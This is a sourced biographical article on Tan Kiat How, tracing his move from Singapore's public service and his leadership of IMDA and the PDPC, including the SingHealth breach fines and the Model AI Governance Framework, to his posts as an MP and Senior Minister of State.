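# Tan Kiat How: career from Singapore's civil service and IMDA to Senior Minister of State

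## Education and civil service posts before 2017

Tan Kiat How (born 1977) is a Singaporean politician and former public servant who trained as a computer engineer. As of December 2026, he is Senior Minister of State, a junior ministerial rank, for Digital Development and Information and for Health. The Parliament of Singapore's *Mr Tan Kiat How* lists him as a member for East Coast from the governing People's Action Party. He also chairs REACH, the government's agency for public feedback, and the National Translation Committee, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Guest of Honour*. He worked for the state for close to 20 years before standing for Parliament in July 2020. From January 2017 he ran the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes telecoms, media and the digital economy.

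### Ministries, boards and ranks

Singapore's ministries set policy, and statutory boards carry out much of it. These boards are public agencies that Parliament sets up, each under its own Act, with a chief executive and a ministry overseeing it. IMDA is a statutory board under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which was called the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) until 8 July 2024. Strictly speaking, the civil service covers only the ministries and a few other organs of state, while the "public service" also includes the boards. Tan worked in both the civil service and statutory boards, which is presumably why his CVs use "public service".

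Full ministers head the ministries and sit in the Cabinet, which answers collectively to Parliament for all government policy. Below them come Senior Ministers of State, and below those Ministers of State. Both are MPs who help to run a ministry under its minister and speak for it in the chamber. CNA's *Tan Kiat How on public healthcare service disruption on Oct 13* (2026) has a typical case: Tan taking MPs' questions for the health ministry on 3 November. He is not on the list of Cabinet members of 27 July 2026 in the Prime Minister's Office's *The Cabinet* (2026). The ministers above him are Josephine Teo at MDDI and Ong Ye Kung at Health. (The title "Senior Minister", without "of State", is a different thing altogether: a Cabinet post, which the former prime minister Lee Hsien Loong holds.)

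People can stay at Tan's rank, Senior Minister of State, for a long time. Sim Ann already held it when she answered the question in the Ministry of Finance's *Pioneer Generation Package Outreach Efforts* (2016). She became a full minister only in the July 2026 reshuffle, described in the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments* (2026). Tan's rank did not change in that reshuffle.

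East Coast is a Group Representation Constituency (GRC). Voters choose between teams of candidates, one per party, and the winning team takes all five seats. By law, each team must include at least one candidate from a minority race.

### Scholarship and degrees

Tan studied on a scholarship from the National Computer Board, the statutory board that computerised the government from the 1980s on. Such scholarships are a main route into the upper public service. The state pays for a degree, often at a foreign university, and the student signs a bond to work for the sponsoring agency for a fixed number of years afterwards or repay the money. Tan's CVs do not give the length of his bond, and there is no figure for how many people he competed against. IMDA's *Passion to contribute to Singapore's Digital Future drives growth in Smart Nation Scholarship* (2020) reported that the Smart Nation Scholarship,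 a rough modern equivalent, drew 723 applications for fifteen awards in 2020.

Tan earned bachelor's degrees in computer engineering and economics from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, graduating *summa cum laude* in 2001. He also holds a master's in management science and engineering from Stanford University. The Ministry of National Development's *Mr Tan Kiat How* (2022), the fullest of his official CVs, gives these details but no date for the Stanford degree.

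The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Tan Kiat How*, a speaker biography from his IMDA years, adds that he was a Mason Fellow, on a programme for mid-career officials at Harvard's Kennedy School. The official CVs omit the fellowship. The claim is probably right, because conference biographies usually come from the speaker's own office, but again there is no year. At least one online profile wrongly gives him degrees from the National University of Singapore and INSEAD and a parliamentary seat in Nee Soon, none of which match the official CVs.

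The National Computer Board, which sponsored Tan, no longer existed by the time he graduated. Yong Ying-i had merged it with the telecoms regulator in 1999 to form the Infocomm Development Authority (IDA) and became IDA's first chief executive, according to IMDA's *Appointment of new Chairman and Board Members to the IDA Board* (2015). Tan's scholarship therefore almost certainly dates from before the merger.

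His first job was as an IT consultant at the Ministry of Education. He was bonded to a computer agency, which most likely posted him there, since the National Computer Board, and later IDA, sent its own staff to ministries to plan and run their systems. There is no account of what he worked on there or when he started and left. The official CVs list all his posts before 2017 in order, but without dates. His "close to 20 years" of service before June 2020 must have begun at about the time he graduated, so his later studies probably took place during his career.

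### The Infocomm Development Authority

The Ministry of National Development says Tan then held "several appointments" at IDA, but no record of their titles survives. IDA licensed and regulated telecoms companies, promoted the technology industry and managed the government's IT. Two projects appear in every version of his biography and place him at IDA in the second half of the 2000s.

Tan "helped to develop" Intelligent Nation 2015 (iN2015), a ten-year masterplan that the government launched in 2006. It set targets for the whole economy, including 80,000 additional jobs, broadband in 90 per cent of homes, and a computer in every home with school-age children. Tan was in his late twenties at the time. Human Resources Online's *Up the ranks* credits Chan Yeng Kit, IDA's chief executive from 2005 to 2007, with leading the plan's development.

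The other was the Next Generation Nationwide Broadband Network, which brought optical fibre to homes and offices across the island. The engineering was ordinary enough. What made the network unusual was its ownership. Fibre to the home is expensive to lay and it makes little sense to lay it twice, so a company that owns the only line into a building can overcharge rivals that need it, or shut them out. IDA dealt with this by splitting the network into three layers:

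- OpenNet built and owned the passive layer, meaning the fibre itself. The rules required structural separation, so that no company selling services over the fibre could control it.
- Nucleus Connect ran the active layer, the switches and other equipment that send data down the fibre, and sold capacity wholesale. It belonged to StarHub, a telecoms company with retail customers of its own, so IDA required it to operate at arm's length and offer everyone the same terms.
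- Retail providers bought that capacity and competed for households and businesses.

Under "open access", a newcomer such as MyRepublic could pay wholesale prices regulated by IDA to use the network and sell fibre broadband nationwide without digging up roads. The government provided grants of up to S$1 billion to build the two lower layers.

It is hard to say how much Tan contributed to the network, and later biographies give him a larger role. When he got the IMDA job, the trade news site Mobile World Live wrote that he had helped to develop the plan and implement the network. IAPP wrote that he "implemented" it. Once he was a politician, the Parliament of Singapore's *Tan Kiat How* said he "drove the implementation". All three could fairly describe a mid-level official with a large role in the roll-out. The oldest and most modest wording is the safest to rely on.

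### From the Ministry of Finance to the Pioneer Generation Office

He moved from IDA to the Ministry of Finance to head its economic programmes department. The ministry's programmes departments review other ministries' spending plans before money is granted, and his dealt with the economic ones. The dates of this post are also missing, but he must have started before August 2014, when his next job began.

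That job is the best documented of his early career, and it had little to do with computers. In early 2014 the government announced the Pioneer Generation Package, S$8 billion of health benefits for about 450,000 citizens who were born before 1950 and had been citizens since before 1987. It subsidised their outpatient care and their premiums for MediShield Life, the national health insurance. Few people could follow the package, because the subsidies varied with the illness and with any other schemes a person was already on. In a survey that March, three in ten Singaporeans had not heard of it, and four in ten of those who had were unsure what it offered (Sim and Toh, 2014, *Pioneer Generation Office will coordinate, train 'PG ambassadors'*).

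In August 2014, Tan started the Pioneer Generation Office, which recruited volunteers to visit older people at home and explain the benefits in person. The Ministry of Finance funded the office, which helps to explain why Tan, one of the ministry's department heads, got the task. Formally, the office was a division of the People's Association, the statutory board that runs Singapore's grassroots organisations. Ong (2024), in *Speech by Minister for Health Mr Ong Ye Kung*, repeated Tan's recollection that the office started in a storeroom in Tampines, a housing estate in eastern Singapore, and described recruiters interviewing candidates over coffee in a shopping mall. By the end of 2014, the team had doubled to 100.

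Visits began that October. Analysts at the Ministry of Finance mapped where the pioneers lived and passed on their age, sex and ethnicity. The office started with the precincts where more pioneers needed help, and matched volunteers to households by language. Serene Peh, a deputy director at the office, told the Public Service Division's *Going The Last Mile For Pioneers* that the planning covered such details as how many volunteers should visit a Malay man living alone and whether they should be men or women. Volunteers often had to visit several times before they found anyone home.

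They also reported back that several common drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and high cholesterol were not subsidised, and the office told the Ministry of Health. For the wider campaign, the government set aside its rule against explaining policy in Chinese dialects, because many of the pioneers spoke little else. Its agencies had not used dialects for this purpose since the Speak Mandarin Campaign of 1979, according to Ethos' *Communicating to Our Pioneer Generation* (2016).

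According to Tan's official CVs, the office recruited 3,000 volunteers in two years under him and used them to "reach out to almost 500,000 seniors". The volunteer figure is accurate, but the figure for seniors should be treated with more caution because it exceeds the number of pioneers, which was about 434,000 in December 2015. Sim Ann told Parliament that volunteers had visited 240,000 pioneers by the end of February 2016. She called that about six in ten, though it is 55 per cent. In May the Public Service Division put the share at just over 60 per cent. The office was aiming for at least 75 per cent, or roughly 325,000 people, by the third quarter, the two-year mark.

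In August 2016 the office took on 90,000 more citizens aged 65 and over who were not pioneers, bringing the number it was meant to serve to a little over 500,000, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Pioneer Generation Office's (PGO) Outreach Efforts* (2017). The CVs' figure of half a million looks like the size of this group, or perhaps a count of everyone the volunteers tried to contact. It is very unlikely to be the number of people volunteers visited at home within two years. Volunteers did engage close to 350,000 seniors between August 2016 and September 2017, but Tan was at IMDA for most of that period.

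The office also cannot take credit for making the package known, because advertising had done that before the first home visit. Surveys by MCI and the Ministry of Finance found that awareness among pioneers rose from 65 to 95 per cent between July and September 2014. The visits could add understanding and reassurance. In August 2015, 87 per cent of pioneers felt assured that their healthcare would be significantly more affordable, and Geraldine Pang of the Ministry of Finance said the volunteers had been effective at giving that assurance, especially to older pioneers who were illiterate or lived alone. This is the government's judgement of its own programme, and there is no published comparison of similar households with and without a visit. It is still plausible, because newspapers and television had reached these pioneers least.

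In 2018 the office merged with the Agency for Integrated Care, moved under the Ministry of Health and became the Silver Generation Office. By 2024 it had 6,000 volunteers. Parliament's CV of Tan describes starting the office as one of his "more memorable assignments". He has been a junior minister in the Ministry of Health since May 2025.

### Deputy Secretary at the Ministry of Communications and Information

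Tan's last post before IMDA was Deputy Secretary (Cyber and Technology) at MCI. A deputy secretary is a senior civil servant one step below the permanent secretary, who runs a ministry's staff. Tan took up the post after the Pioneer Generation Office was founded in August 2014 and held it by December 2016, but his exact start date is unknown. If he stayed at the office for most of the two years listed in his CVs, he cannot have been at MCI for long.

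Cybersecurity was a new responsibility for the ministry. The government had set up the national Cyber Security Agency (CSA) in April 2015 as part of the Prime Minister's Office, with MCI managing it. Singapore published its first national cybersecurity strategy in October 2016. The strategy aimed to protect the computer systems behind essential services, make cyberspace safer for businesses and the public, build up a local cybersecurity industry and workforce, and cooperate with other countries. In it, the government also promised a Cybersecurity Act, which Parliament passed in 2018.

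According to IAPP's biography, Tan was "involved in refining" this strategy with CSA, while the Ministry of National Development's CV says he "led the shaping of the national cybersecurity masterplan". The second wording is a little confusing because IDA had published a National Cyber Security Masterplan in 2013. But Parliament's CV links the work to his years at MCI and IMDA, so the wording almost certainly refers to the 2016 strategy. CSA published that strategy and had its own chief executive, David Koh, so "involved in" is the more plausible claim. Tan left the ministry within three months of the strategy's publication, succeeding Gabriel Lim at IMDA on 1 January 2017.

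## Chief executive of IMDA and data protection commissioner, 2017 to 2020

Tan became chief executive of IMDA and Commissioner of the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) on 1 January 2017. The government had created IMDA on 1 October 2016 by merging two statutory boards, his old employer IDA and the Media Development Authority (MDA), which classified films, licensed broadcasters and funded local productions. The two boards increasingly dealt with the same firms, because phone companies were selling television and television was moving to the internet. IDA's government IT arm became a separate board, the Government Technology Agency, on the day of the merger. IMDA also took on the work of the PDPC, which enforces Singapore's data protection law, and its chief executive served as Commissioner.

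The Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Appointments (22 Dec 2016)* (2016) shows that Gabriel Lim, who ran MDA, became IMDA's chief executive-designate in May 2016 and its first chief executive that October. Lim then became permanent secretary of the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI). It therefore cannot be literally true that Tan was appointed "to lead the merger", as described in MCI's *New Chief Executive appointed to Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2020).

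The legal merger was complete by the time Tan arrived, and Lim had spent five months preparing it. Tan still had to combine two staffs and two sets of rules, which was slower work. There is no detailed account of how he did this. Yong Ying-i, who had carried out the 1999 merger that formed IDA and was MCI's permanent secretary by 2020, said in a farewell compliment that Tan had built "a strong and cohesive organisation". The rules took longer to combine than the staff. Telecoms and media kept separate competition codes until 2022, although IMDA first consulted on a joint one in 2019.

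### Promoter and regulator

IMDA gives grants to some of the companies it licenses and can fine. The usual worry is that such an agency will be lenient with an industry it wants to see grow. In the International Institute of Communications' *Q&A with Tan Kiat How* (June 2017), Tan was asked how promoting and regulating the industry fitted together, and he called the two roles "complementary".

He argued that competitive markets generally use scarce resources well, so the state should step in only where there is a gap or a failure. It can do so through regulation or funding, and an agency that can do both can choose whichever suits the problem. His example was the national fibre network, which had needed both grants and open-access rules. By 2017 a household could buy a 1 Gbps connection for less than S$40 a month.

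Cheap wholesale fibre is a fair but easy example, because it suited both customers and most of the industry. Mobile service is a harder test, because a fourth operator was bound to take revenue from Singapore's existing three. IMDA still reserved spectrum (the radio frequencies that networks run on) for a newcomer, and the Australian company TPG Telecom won it. Tan's argument still holds in this case, since he wanted to promote competition, whatever it cost the incumbents.

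The two roles did conflict over 5G. IMDA decided that there was enough suitable spectrum for only two good nationwide networks. In April 2020 it chose Singtel and a joint venture between StarHub and M1, and turned TPG down. The winners had to sell wholesale access to other operators, which reduced the effect on competition. Still, IMDA had accepted fewer competing networks in exchange for better ones, and an agency with no duty to promote 5G might have weighed that trade-off differently.

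His answer also leaves out much of what IMDA regulates. Tan's claim holds up reasonably well for telecoms but hardly applies to media content. Film classification, for example, does not correct a market failure. In January 2018 IMDA refused a rating to *Radiance of Resistance*, a documentary about two Palestinian girls, which kept it out of a local film festival. From October 2019 IMDA also housed the office that administers ministers' correction orders under Singapore's law against online falsehoods. IMDA funds Singaporean film-makers too, and an argument about efficient markets does not address whether that role is compatible with censoring films.

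### The results credited to him

The ministry's 2020 release gives the fullest list of what IMDA achieved under Tan. The figures are the ministry's own, and a release announcing a chief executive's departure is unlikely to include bad news.

IMDA launched SMEs Go Digital in early 2017 to help small and medium-sized firms digitalise. The programme selected proven products for each sector and encouraged firms to adopt them. Tan told the International Institute of Communications that for cleaning companies, these products were robots. In less than three years, the programme had helped more than 20,000 firms digitalise. That is a respectable total, but Singapore has well over 200,000 such firms, so the programme had reached fewer than one in ten. The total also counts every firm that received help, whether or not the help improved its business.

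The TechSkills Accelerator, which retrains people for technology work, had filled over 100,000 training places and placed close to 6,000 trainees in jobs. Tan had said in June 2017 that 12,000 professionals had benefited, so most of the growth probably came during his tenure. Because one person can take several courses, the number of job placements is a better measure of the programme's results than the number of training places. Some of those 6,000 people would have found technology jobs without the programme, and the ministry did not estimate how many.

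For some of the other items, the dates matter:

- TPG won its spectrum in December 2016, when Lim was still in charge. Tan oversaw the roll-out, and TPG began selling its service in 2020.
- IMDA picked the 5G winners under Tan but made the final awards on 24 June 2020, four days after he left.
- The SG Digital Office, which was to send 1,000 "digital ambassadors" to teach older people and food-stall owners to use digital tools, started only weeks before his departure. The idea closely resembles the Pioneer Generation Office, and he can reasonably take credit for it. Its results came under his successor.

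The ministry also credits him with expanding the Singapore Media Festival fourfold, to about 90,000 participants, and with guiding IMDA's part in digital trade agreements with Australia, New Zealand and Chile. Two other ministries worked on those agreements, so his contribution is hard to judge.

### The SingHealth decision

On 14 January 2019 Tan, as Commissioner, imposed the two largest fines in PDPC's history up to then. The fines were S$750,000 for Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), which ran the IT systems of Singapore's public hospitals, and S$250,000 for SingHealth, the country's largest public healthcare group. The data protection law does not apply to government agencies, but it covered both bodies because they were companies, though state-owned.

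The attackers had got into a SingHealth workstation in August 2017, probably through a phishing email. They spent months moving through the network to the patient database, and copied records between 27 June and 4 July 2018, when an IHiS administrator noticed strange queries and stopped them. They took the names, addresses, identity numbers and other personal details of about 1.5 million patients, along with records of the medicines dispensed to about 160,000 of them as outpatients. They searched repeatedly for the records of the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong.

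The law requires a contractor that processes personal data to protect it with reasonable security arrangements. The organisation that hired the contractor has the same duty, as if it were processing the data itself, so SingHealth could not avoid responsibility by arguing that security was its contractor's job. Both companies can therefore be at fault for the same breach, and PDPC (2019) found a different failure in each.

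IHiS had not taken adequate security measures, and SingHealth had mishandled the warnings. The SingHealth officer responsible for security incidents did not know the response process well, relied too much on IHiS, and neither understood how serious the information from IHiS was nor tried to find out. The officer was an IHiS employee posted to SingHealth, which shows how little security expertise SingHealth had of its own. PDPC still held SingHealth responsible for the lapse.

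The law then allowed a fine of up to S$1 million for each organisation, so IHiS paid three-quarters of the maximum and SingHealth a quarter. PDPC set the fines this high because the breach was the largest Singapore had ever had and patient data is sensitive. In mitigation, it considered that both companies had cooperated, had acted at once to repair the damage, and were victims of a skilled attacker who had used custom-made tools and worked for more than ten months. PDPC did not quantify any of these factors, but the larger fine for IHiS makes sense because it ran the database and was in charge of its security.

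The fines may have had little effect, since they moved money from two state-owned companies to the state and came to about 67 cents per patient. The public rebuke probably mattered more. SingHealth's chairman, Peter Seah, accepted the decision and apologised to patients, and the group's senior leaders, including its chief executive, voluntarily accepted a financial penalty, according to HealthXchange's *SingHealth takes responsibility as owner of data*.

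The IHiS fine is almost certainly still the record. It was the largest in October 2025, when Koh (2025), in *Marina Bay Sands fined $315,000 over 2023 data breach*, reported the fine that replaced SingHealth's as the second largest. The larger penalties of November 2026 were far smaller than the IHiS fine. Hamzah (2026), in *Top law firm Rajah & Tann fined S$247,000 for data breach*, describes a case that resembles SingHealth's in some ways. A security vendor warned the firm three times in three days, and the firm's cybersecurity manager dismissed each alert. PDPC had originally set that fine at S$317,000. The retailer Courts paid S$178,000 for a breach affecting 946,972 people, its third since January 2019, according to Lee (2026), in *Courts fined $178,000 for massive data leak*.

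The record has lasted surprisingly long, given how much the maximum fine has risen. Since October 2022 PDPC has been able to fine a company with turnover above S$10 million in Singapore up to 10 per cent of that turnover. MCI and PDPC consulted the public on the bill that made this change in May 2020, in Tan's last weeks as Commissioner. Marina Bay Sands, a casino resort that earned S$965 million in a single quarter of 2025, paid less than half of what IHiS had paid under the old limit. The medical data involved and the scale of the SingHealth breach explain part of the difference. Even so, PDPC fined much closer to its maximum under Tan than it has in these later cases.

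### A "viable middle ground" on AI

Three days after the government disclosed the SingHealth attack in July 2018, Tan spoke about AI at a conference of privacy professionals. He did not mention the attack, though he named cybersecurity as a key concern. *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC* (Tan, 2018) is his clearest statement of how he thought a regulator should treat a new technology.

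He said strict data protection law might earn a country a name for empowering consumers, but could also put off business and stifle innovation. If the regulator stayed silent, however, the public might not trust AI and would be slow to use it. He saw a "viable middle ground" in which the regulator acknowledged and addressed consumers' concerns while leaving room for the technology to develop and for companies, which had only begun to explore it.

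In this argument, AI spreads more slowly if strict law discourages companies or if the regulator's silence discourages customers. Protection is justified because it builds trust, which is also the basis of the 2017 argument about complementary roles. This reasoning holds as long as people can see the harm and avoid the companies that cause it. It is weaker for harms that nobody notices, such as a biased model turning down loan applicants who never learn why. Tan said that PDPC could not ignore consumers' concerns, but he offered no test for when law should replace guidance.

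The middle ground had three parts, which the communications minister, S Iswaran, had announced that June. The first was an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, which brought together technology providers, companies that used AI and consumer representatives. The second was a research programme on the subject at Singapore Management University's law school. The third was a PDPC discussion paper proposing a framework for companies, which PDPC would develop with the council over the following months.

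The paper was based on "accountability", a recurring idea in Tan's time as Commissioner, and applied it to AI, a field that had no rules of its own. Under this approach, a company works out its own risks, sets its own policies and must be able to show that it follows them, whereas under prescriptive compliance the regulator lists what companies must do and checks that they do it. PDPC's *New Commissioner for Personal Data Protection Commission* (2020) credits Tan with moving Singapore's data protection regime from prescriptive compliance towards accountability, and with a role in launching a trustmark for companies with exemplary practices.

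### The Model AI Governance Framework

Iswaran launched the finished framework on 23 January 2019 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, nine days after the SingHealth decision. The discussion paper had identified areas for companies to think about, and the framework added concrete measures, according to IMDA's *Collaboration with World Economic Forum’s Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019). Official accounts say Tan "guided" its development, which seems right because he headed the agency that wrote it.

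PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) is voluntary and has two guiding principles. When an organisation uses AI to make decisions, the process should be explainable, transparent and fair. And AI should be "human-centric", meaning that people's interests, including their well-being and safety, come first in its design and use. PDPC conceded that nobody can achieve perfect explainability, transparency or fairness, and asked organisations to strive for them. The practical advice covers four areas:

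- Internal governance: a company decides who answers for its AI systems, trains those people and involves its board. It can use its existing risk management for this or set up something new, such as an ethics review board.
- The decision-making model: the company weighs what it wants from the AI against the risks, then decides how much a human should be involved. A person may make each final decision, adjust the system as it runs, or leave it to act alone. The likelihood and severity of harm should settle the choice, so a medical diagnosis calls for more caution than a bank loan.
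- Operations management: the company checks its data for errors and bias, and keeps monitoring the model once it is in use.
- Customer relationships: the company tells customers how it uses AI and gives them a way to respond.

PDPC acknowledged that the framework does not cover legal liability, intellectual property, the effect of AI on jobs, or the risk of catastrophic failure when a cyber-attack hits an organisation that depends heavily on AI. The last omission is notable so soon after the SingHealth cyber-attack. The framework is not meant for companies that only use off-the-shelf software with AI in it, and following it does not exempt anyone from existing law.

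At the launch, IMDA called the framework the first in Asia to give detailed and readily usable guidance to the private sector. By June 2020, MCI and PDPC were calling it "a first of its kind globally". The earlier claim is safer, but even it needs care because Singapore's central bank had published AI principles for financial firms in November 2018.

The most thorough criticism came from the Non-Profit Working Group on AI, a volunteer group that included data scientists, academics and members of Effective Altruism Singapore. Its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"*, dated 26 June 2019, supported the project and went through the text almost paragraph by paragraph. The group thought the two principles were too briefly defined to be of much use. It wanted them to be concrete and measurable so that PDPC could check companies' performance, for instance by collecting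 samples of their data and decisions. It also noted that the acknowledgements listed only corporations and trade organisations, and asked PDPC to seek out academics and civil society as well.

It also found that the framework's scope was narrower than its broad definition of AI implied. One section assumed that AI makes decisions and another that it learns from data, which left out systems that generate content. Few people outside the field cared about such systems in 2019, but the omission looked much more serious after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

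The group's point about competition is the most relevant to Tan's middle ground. Following the framework takes time and money, so a company that believes its rivals are ignoring it has a reason to ignore it too. A binding rule would remove that reason, but the group did not ask for one here. It suggested instead that PDPC hold meetings where companies could show one another that they meant to comply. This seems a weak remedy, since a company can attend a meeting and still not follow the framework fully.

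Iswaran presented the second edition at Davos in January 2020. It added considerations such as robustness (whether a system copes with unexpected inputs) and reproducibility (whether others can get the same results from it), and widened the section on customers to cover other stakeholders. It came with a self-assessment guide and a collection of company examples, according to IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020). More than 60 organisations contributed to the guide, including Google, Microsoft and DBS Bank.

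Some of this partly addressed the working group's comments, though IMDA did not say which comments had led to which changes. The guide made the framework easier to apply, but companies still assessed themselves. IMDA counted just over fifteen organisations that had adopted the framework or aligned their practices with it, among them HSBC, Mastercard and a Singaporean polytechnic. That is a decent list for a first year, but the number is very small, and large banks and card companies already had compliance departments to do the work.

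IMDA added two voluntary frameworks to the series, one for generative AI in May 2024 and one for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in January 2026.

MCI announced on 15 June 2020 that Tan would leave as part of a "continuing process of leadership renewal". Lew Chuen Hong took over both of Tan's posts on 20 June. Lew was a former chief of the navy who had joined IMDA as a deputy chief executive that May. Tan stood for Parliament in July.

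## Elections and ministerial appointments since 2020

### From regulator to candidate

Tan left IMDA on 20 June 2020 and filed his papers as a candidate for the ruling People's Action Party (PAP) ten days later. On 13 June, while still chief executive, he had joined the PAP's MPs for East Coast and neighbouring Fengshan in a webinar, streamed on Facebook, about schemes to help businesses, workers and older people go digital. MCI announced his departure on 15 June. The next day, *Outgoing IMDA CEO Tan Kiat How tipped to run in East Coast* (Guan Zhen Tan, 2020) reported that he looked likely to stand in East Coast. Tan Kiat How told journalists that he would take "a short break" and that it would be premature to share his plans. The PAP presented him as a candidate on 25 June, and he won his seat on 10 July.

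The webinar was defensible because it covered IMDA's own work, and agency heads do explain their programmes to MPs and residents. It looks worse in hindsight because all the MPs belonged to one party, an election was weeks away and Tan was about to join their team. The PAP almost certainly approached him while he was still in office, since it could hardly have recruited him in the five days after he left.

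Moves from public service into politics had already come up in Parliament in January 2018, during debate on a bill that stopped ministers from directing public agencies over particular people or cases. In *Public Sector Governance Bill*, a speech for the opposition Workers' Party, Perera (2018) supported the bill but warned that an official who hopes to become a minister may guess what the current minister wants and do it unasked, which a ban on giving orders cannot prevent. He did not claim that this was already happening. He proposed a compulsory break of about three years between public service and politics, so that nobody could be rewarded immediately and future ministers would gain some experience outside government. He noted that officers of Singapore's central bank already had to wait before joining a financial institution.

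Ong Ye Kung, now Tan's minister at the Ministry of Health, replied for the government. Ong (2018), in *Reply on Public Sector (Governance) Bill*, said that good officials should anticipate their ministers' priorities and that service rules already required them to be politically impartial. He rejected the comparison with the central bank because the bank regulates profit-seeking firms, whereas civil servants and politicians do not regulate each other. On giving people time to reflect, he said anyone entering politics already thought very deeply about it.

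Ong's point about regulation applies better to an official at the Ministry of Finance than to the head of IMDA, which licenses the broadcasters that cover elections and administers correction orders against online falsehoods. In the same reply, Ong cited IMDA as an example of a board whose licensing decisions ministers may not interfere with. That restriction protects a chief executive from pressure but does not address Perera's concern about ambition.

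There is no sign that Tan favoured the PAP at IMDA, and the two largest data protection fines he imposed were on state-owned companies. This is only weakly reassuring, because the conduct Perera described would leave little evidence. A three-year break would have kept Tan out of politics until the 2025 election, which is a significant drawback if he was good at the job.

The argument returned before that election, when another group of officials resigned. In *GE2025*, the newsletter We, The Citizens objected that nearly all of them joined the same party, and that the timing suggested the party had courted them while they held non-partisan posts. It did not object in principle to former public servants entering politics. The usual defence is that they have experience of running large organisations, which was true of Tan. In a party profile quoted by Wiki.sg's *Tan Kiat How (Singapore Politician)*,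 he described politics as "an extension of my service to my country". That reason sounds sincere, but it doesn't separate serving the state from serving the party, which was the newsletter's complaint.

### Two contests in East Coast

East Coast was one of the PAP's less secure seats in 2020. Two of its MPs were retiring, and new boundaries had merged Fengshan into it, raising the electorate from 96,493 to 120,238. The party did not reveal who would lead its team until nomination day, 30 June, when Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat filed to stand there instead of in Tampines, his seat since 2011. Malay Mail listed the rest of the team as Tan Kiat How, the only newcomer, and sitting MPs Maliki Osman, Jessica Tan and Cheryl Chan. Their only opponent was the Workers' Party.

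Analysts quoted in RSIS's *Singapore GE* (2020) thought the PAP had moved Heng to hold off the Workers' Party. One of them, Alan Chong, said voters were unlikely to want to unseat Heng. The PAP won with 53.39 per cent of the vote (61,144 to 53,375), its second-narrowest victory of the election. Because voters choose a whole team, the result does not measure Tan's own support. He might well have lost on a team without Heng.

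By the election of 3 May 2025, Heng, Maliki and Chan had retired. *GE2025* (2025), from the PAP magazine Petir, introduced a team led by Edwin Tong, then culture minister, with Tan and Jessica Tan as incumbents. The newcomers included Dinesh Vasu Dash, former chief executive of the Agency for Integrated Care, which had absorbed Tan's Pioneer Generation Office in 2018. Dinesh took much the same route as Tan, becoming a Minister of State less than three weeks after the vote.

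The PAP team won 80,105 votes and the Workers' Party 56,288, according to the Government Gazette's *Statement of Poll* (2025). The PAP's share was therefore 58.73 per cent. Some newspapers reported 58.76 per cent on the morning after the election, probably because officials had not yet counted the overseas votes.

The PAP's share in East Coast rose by 5.3 percentage points between the two elections, compared with 4.3 points nationally, so most of the improvement probably reflected the national swing. The electorate had also grown by a quarter, to 151,073, after the boundaries changed again. Still, without Heng on the team, the PAP's majority tripled from 7,769 votes to 23,817.

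### Appointments

Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, gave Tan a government post as soon as he entered Parliament. He was one of six first-time MPs to get one, as Zhang (2020), in *6 new PAP MPs to be appointed by PM Lee as officeholders*, reported. His posts since then are:

| From | Posts |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2020 | Minister of State, Prime Minister's Office and Ministry of National Development; chairman of REACH |
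| 15 May 2021 | Minister of State, MCI and National Development (leaves the Prime Minister's Office) |
| 13 June 2022 | Senior Minister of State, MCI and National Development |
| 8 July 2024 | Same posts; MCI becomes MDDI |
| 23 May 2025 | Senior Minister of State, MDDI and Health (leaves National Development) |

Most of these dates come from the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (July 2020)* and its notices of April 2021, May 2024 and May 2025. Petir's *Lawrence Wong promoted to DPM + everything you need to know* (2022) and the news site Mothership (2022) both give 13 June as the date of the 2022 promotion.

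Parliament's page on Tan omits his year as Minister of State at MCI and gives 13 July 2022 as the start of his senior post at National Development. It also gives 12 June as the end of his junior post there, so "July" is almost certainly a mistake for "June".

In 2021, less than eleven months after leaving IMDA, Tan moved to the ministry that oversees it as a junior minister. Josephine Teo became the minister there on the same day and has been his superior since. When the government renamed the ministry in 2024, it said the new name reflected the ministry's role in driving the national digital agenda. Media and public communications stayed part of its work.

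Four of the six newcomers in 2020 started as Ministers of State, and Tan Kiat How was the first of them to be promoted. Desmond Tan followed two years later, while Gan Siow Huang and Alvin Tan have stayed at the lower rank. Others have overtaken Tan Kiat How since 2022, including Jasmin Lau. She became a Minister of State at MDDI in May 2025, and in the July 2026 reshuffle she became a Senior Minister of State there and Acting Minister for Manpower.

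### Cats, dogs and parks at National Development

The Ministry of National Development is responsible for land use, public housing and parks, and several of Tan's speeches there were about the work of the National Parks Board (NParks), one of its statutory boards. In his *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at the Committee of Supply Debate* (2024), part of the annual budget debate, he reported on the plan to make Singapore a "City in Nature". NParks had finished Lakeside Garden in the west of the island, was about to reopen the Chinese and Japanese Gardens, and was improving and linking 13 parks along the Southern Ridges and the west coast.

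NParks also runs the Animal and Veterinary Service, and Tan became best known in this portfolio for ending a ban on cats. Most Singaporeans live in Housing and Development Board (HDB) flats, where cats were banned from 1989, with fines of up to S$4,000. The authorities rarely enforced the ban, so many people kept cats anyway, and some hid them. One owner told the South China Morning Post, in *As Singapore prepares to lift cat ban in HDB flats*, that she had been hiding hers for three years.

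NParks opened a six-month consultation in September 2022 (Ministry of National Development, 2022). On 2 March 2023, Tan told Parliament that the government would look at allowing cats in flats. The consultation had received more than 30,000 responses by then (Mothership, 2023).

On 2 December 2023, he presented the proposal to allow up to two cats per flat, each with a licence and a microchip. Malay Mail (2023) reported that the limit was meant to balance what cat owners wanted against a "harmonious living environment for all". Licences and chips would help the authorities respond to disease outbreaks and trace irresponsible owners. In the same *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at Pet's Day Out*, he also mentioned a planned council to regulate vets and looser rules that let families in HDB flats adopt larger mixed-breed dogs.

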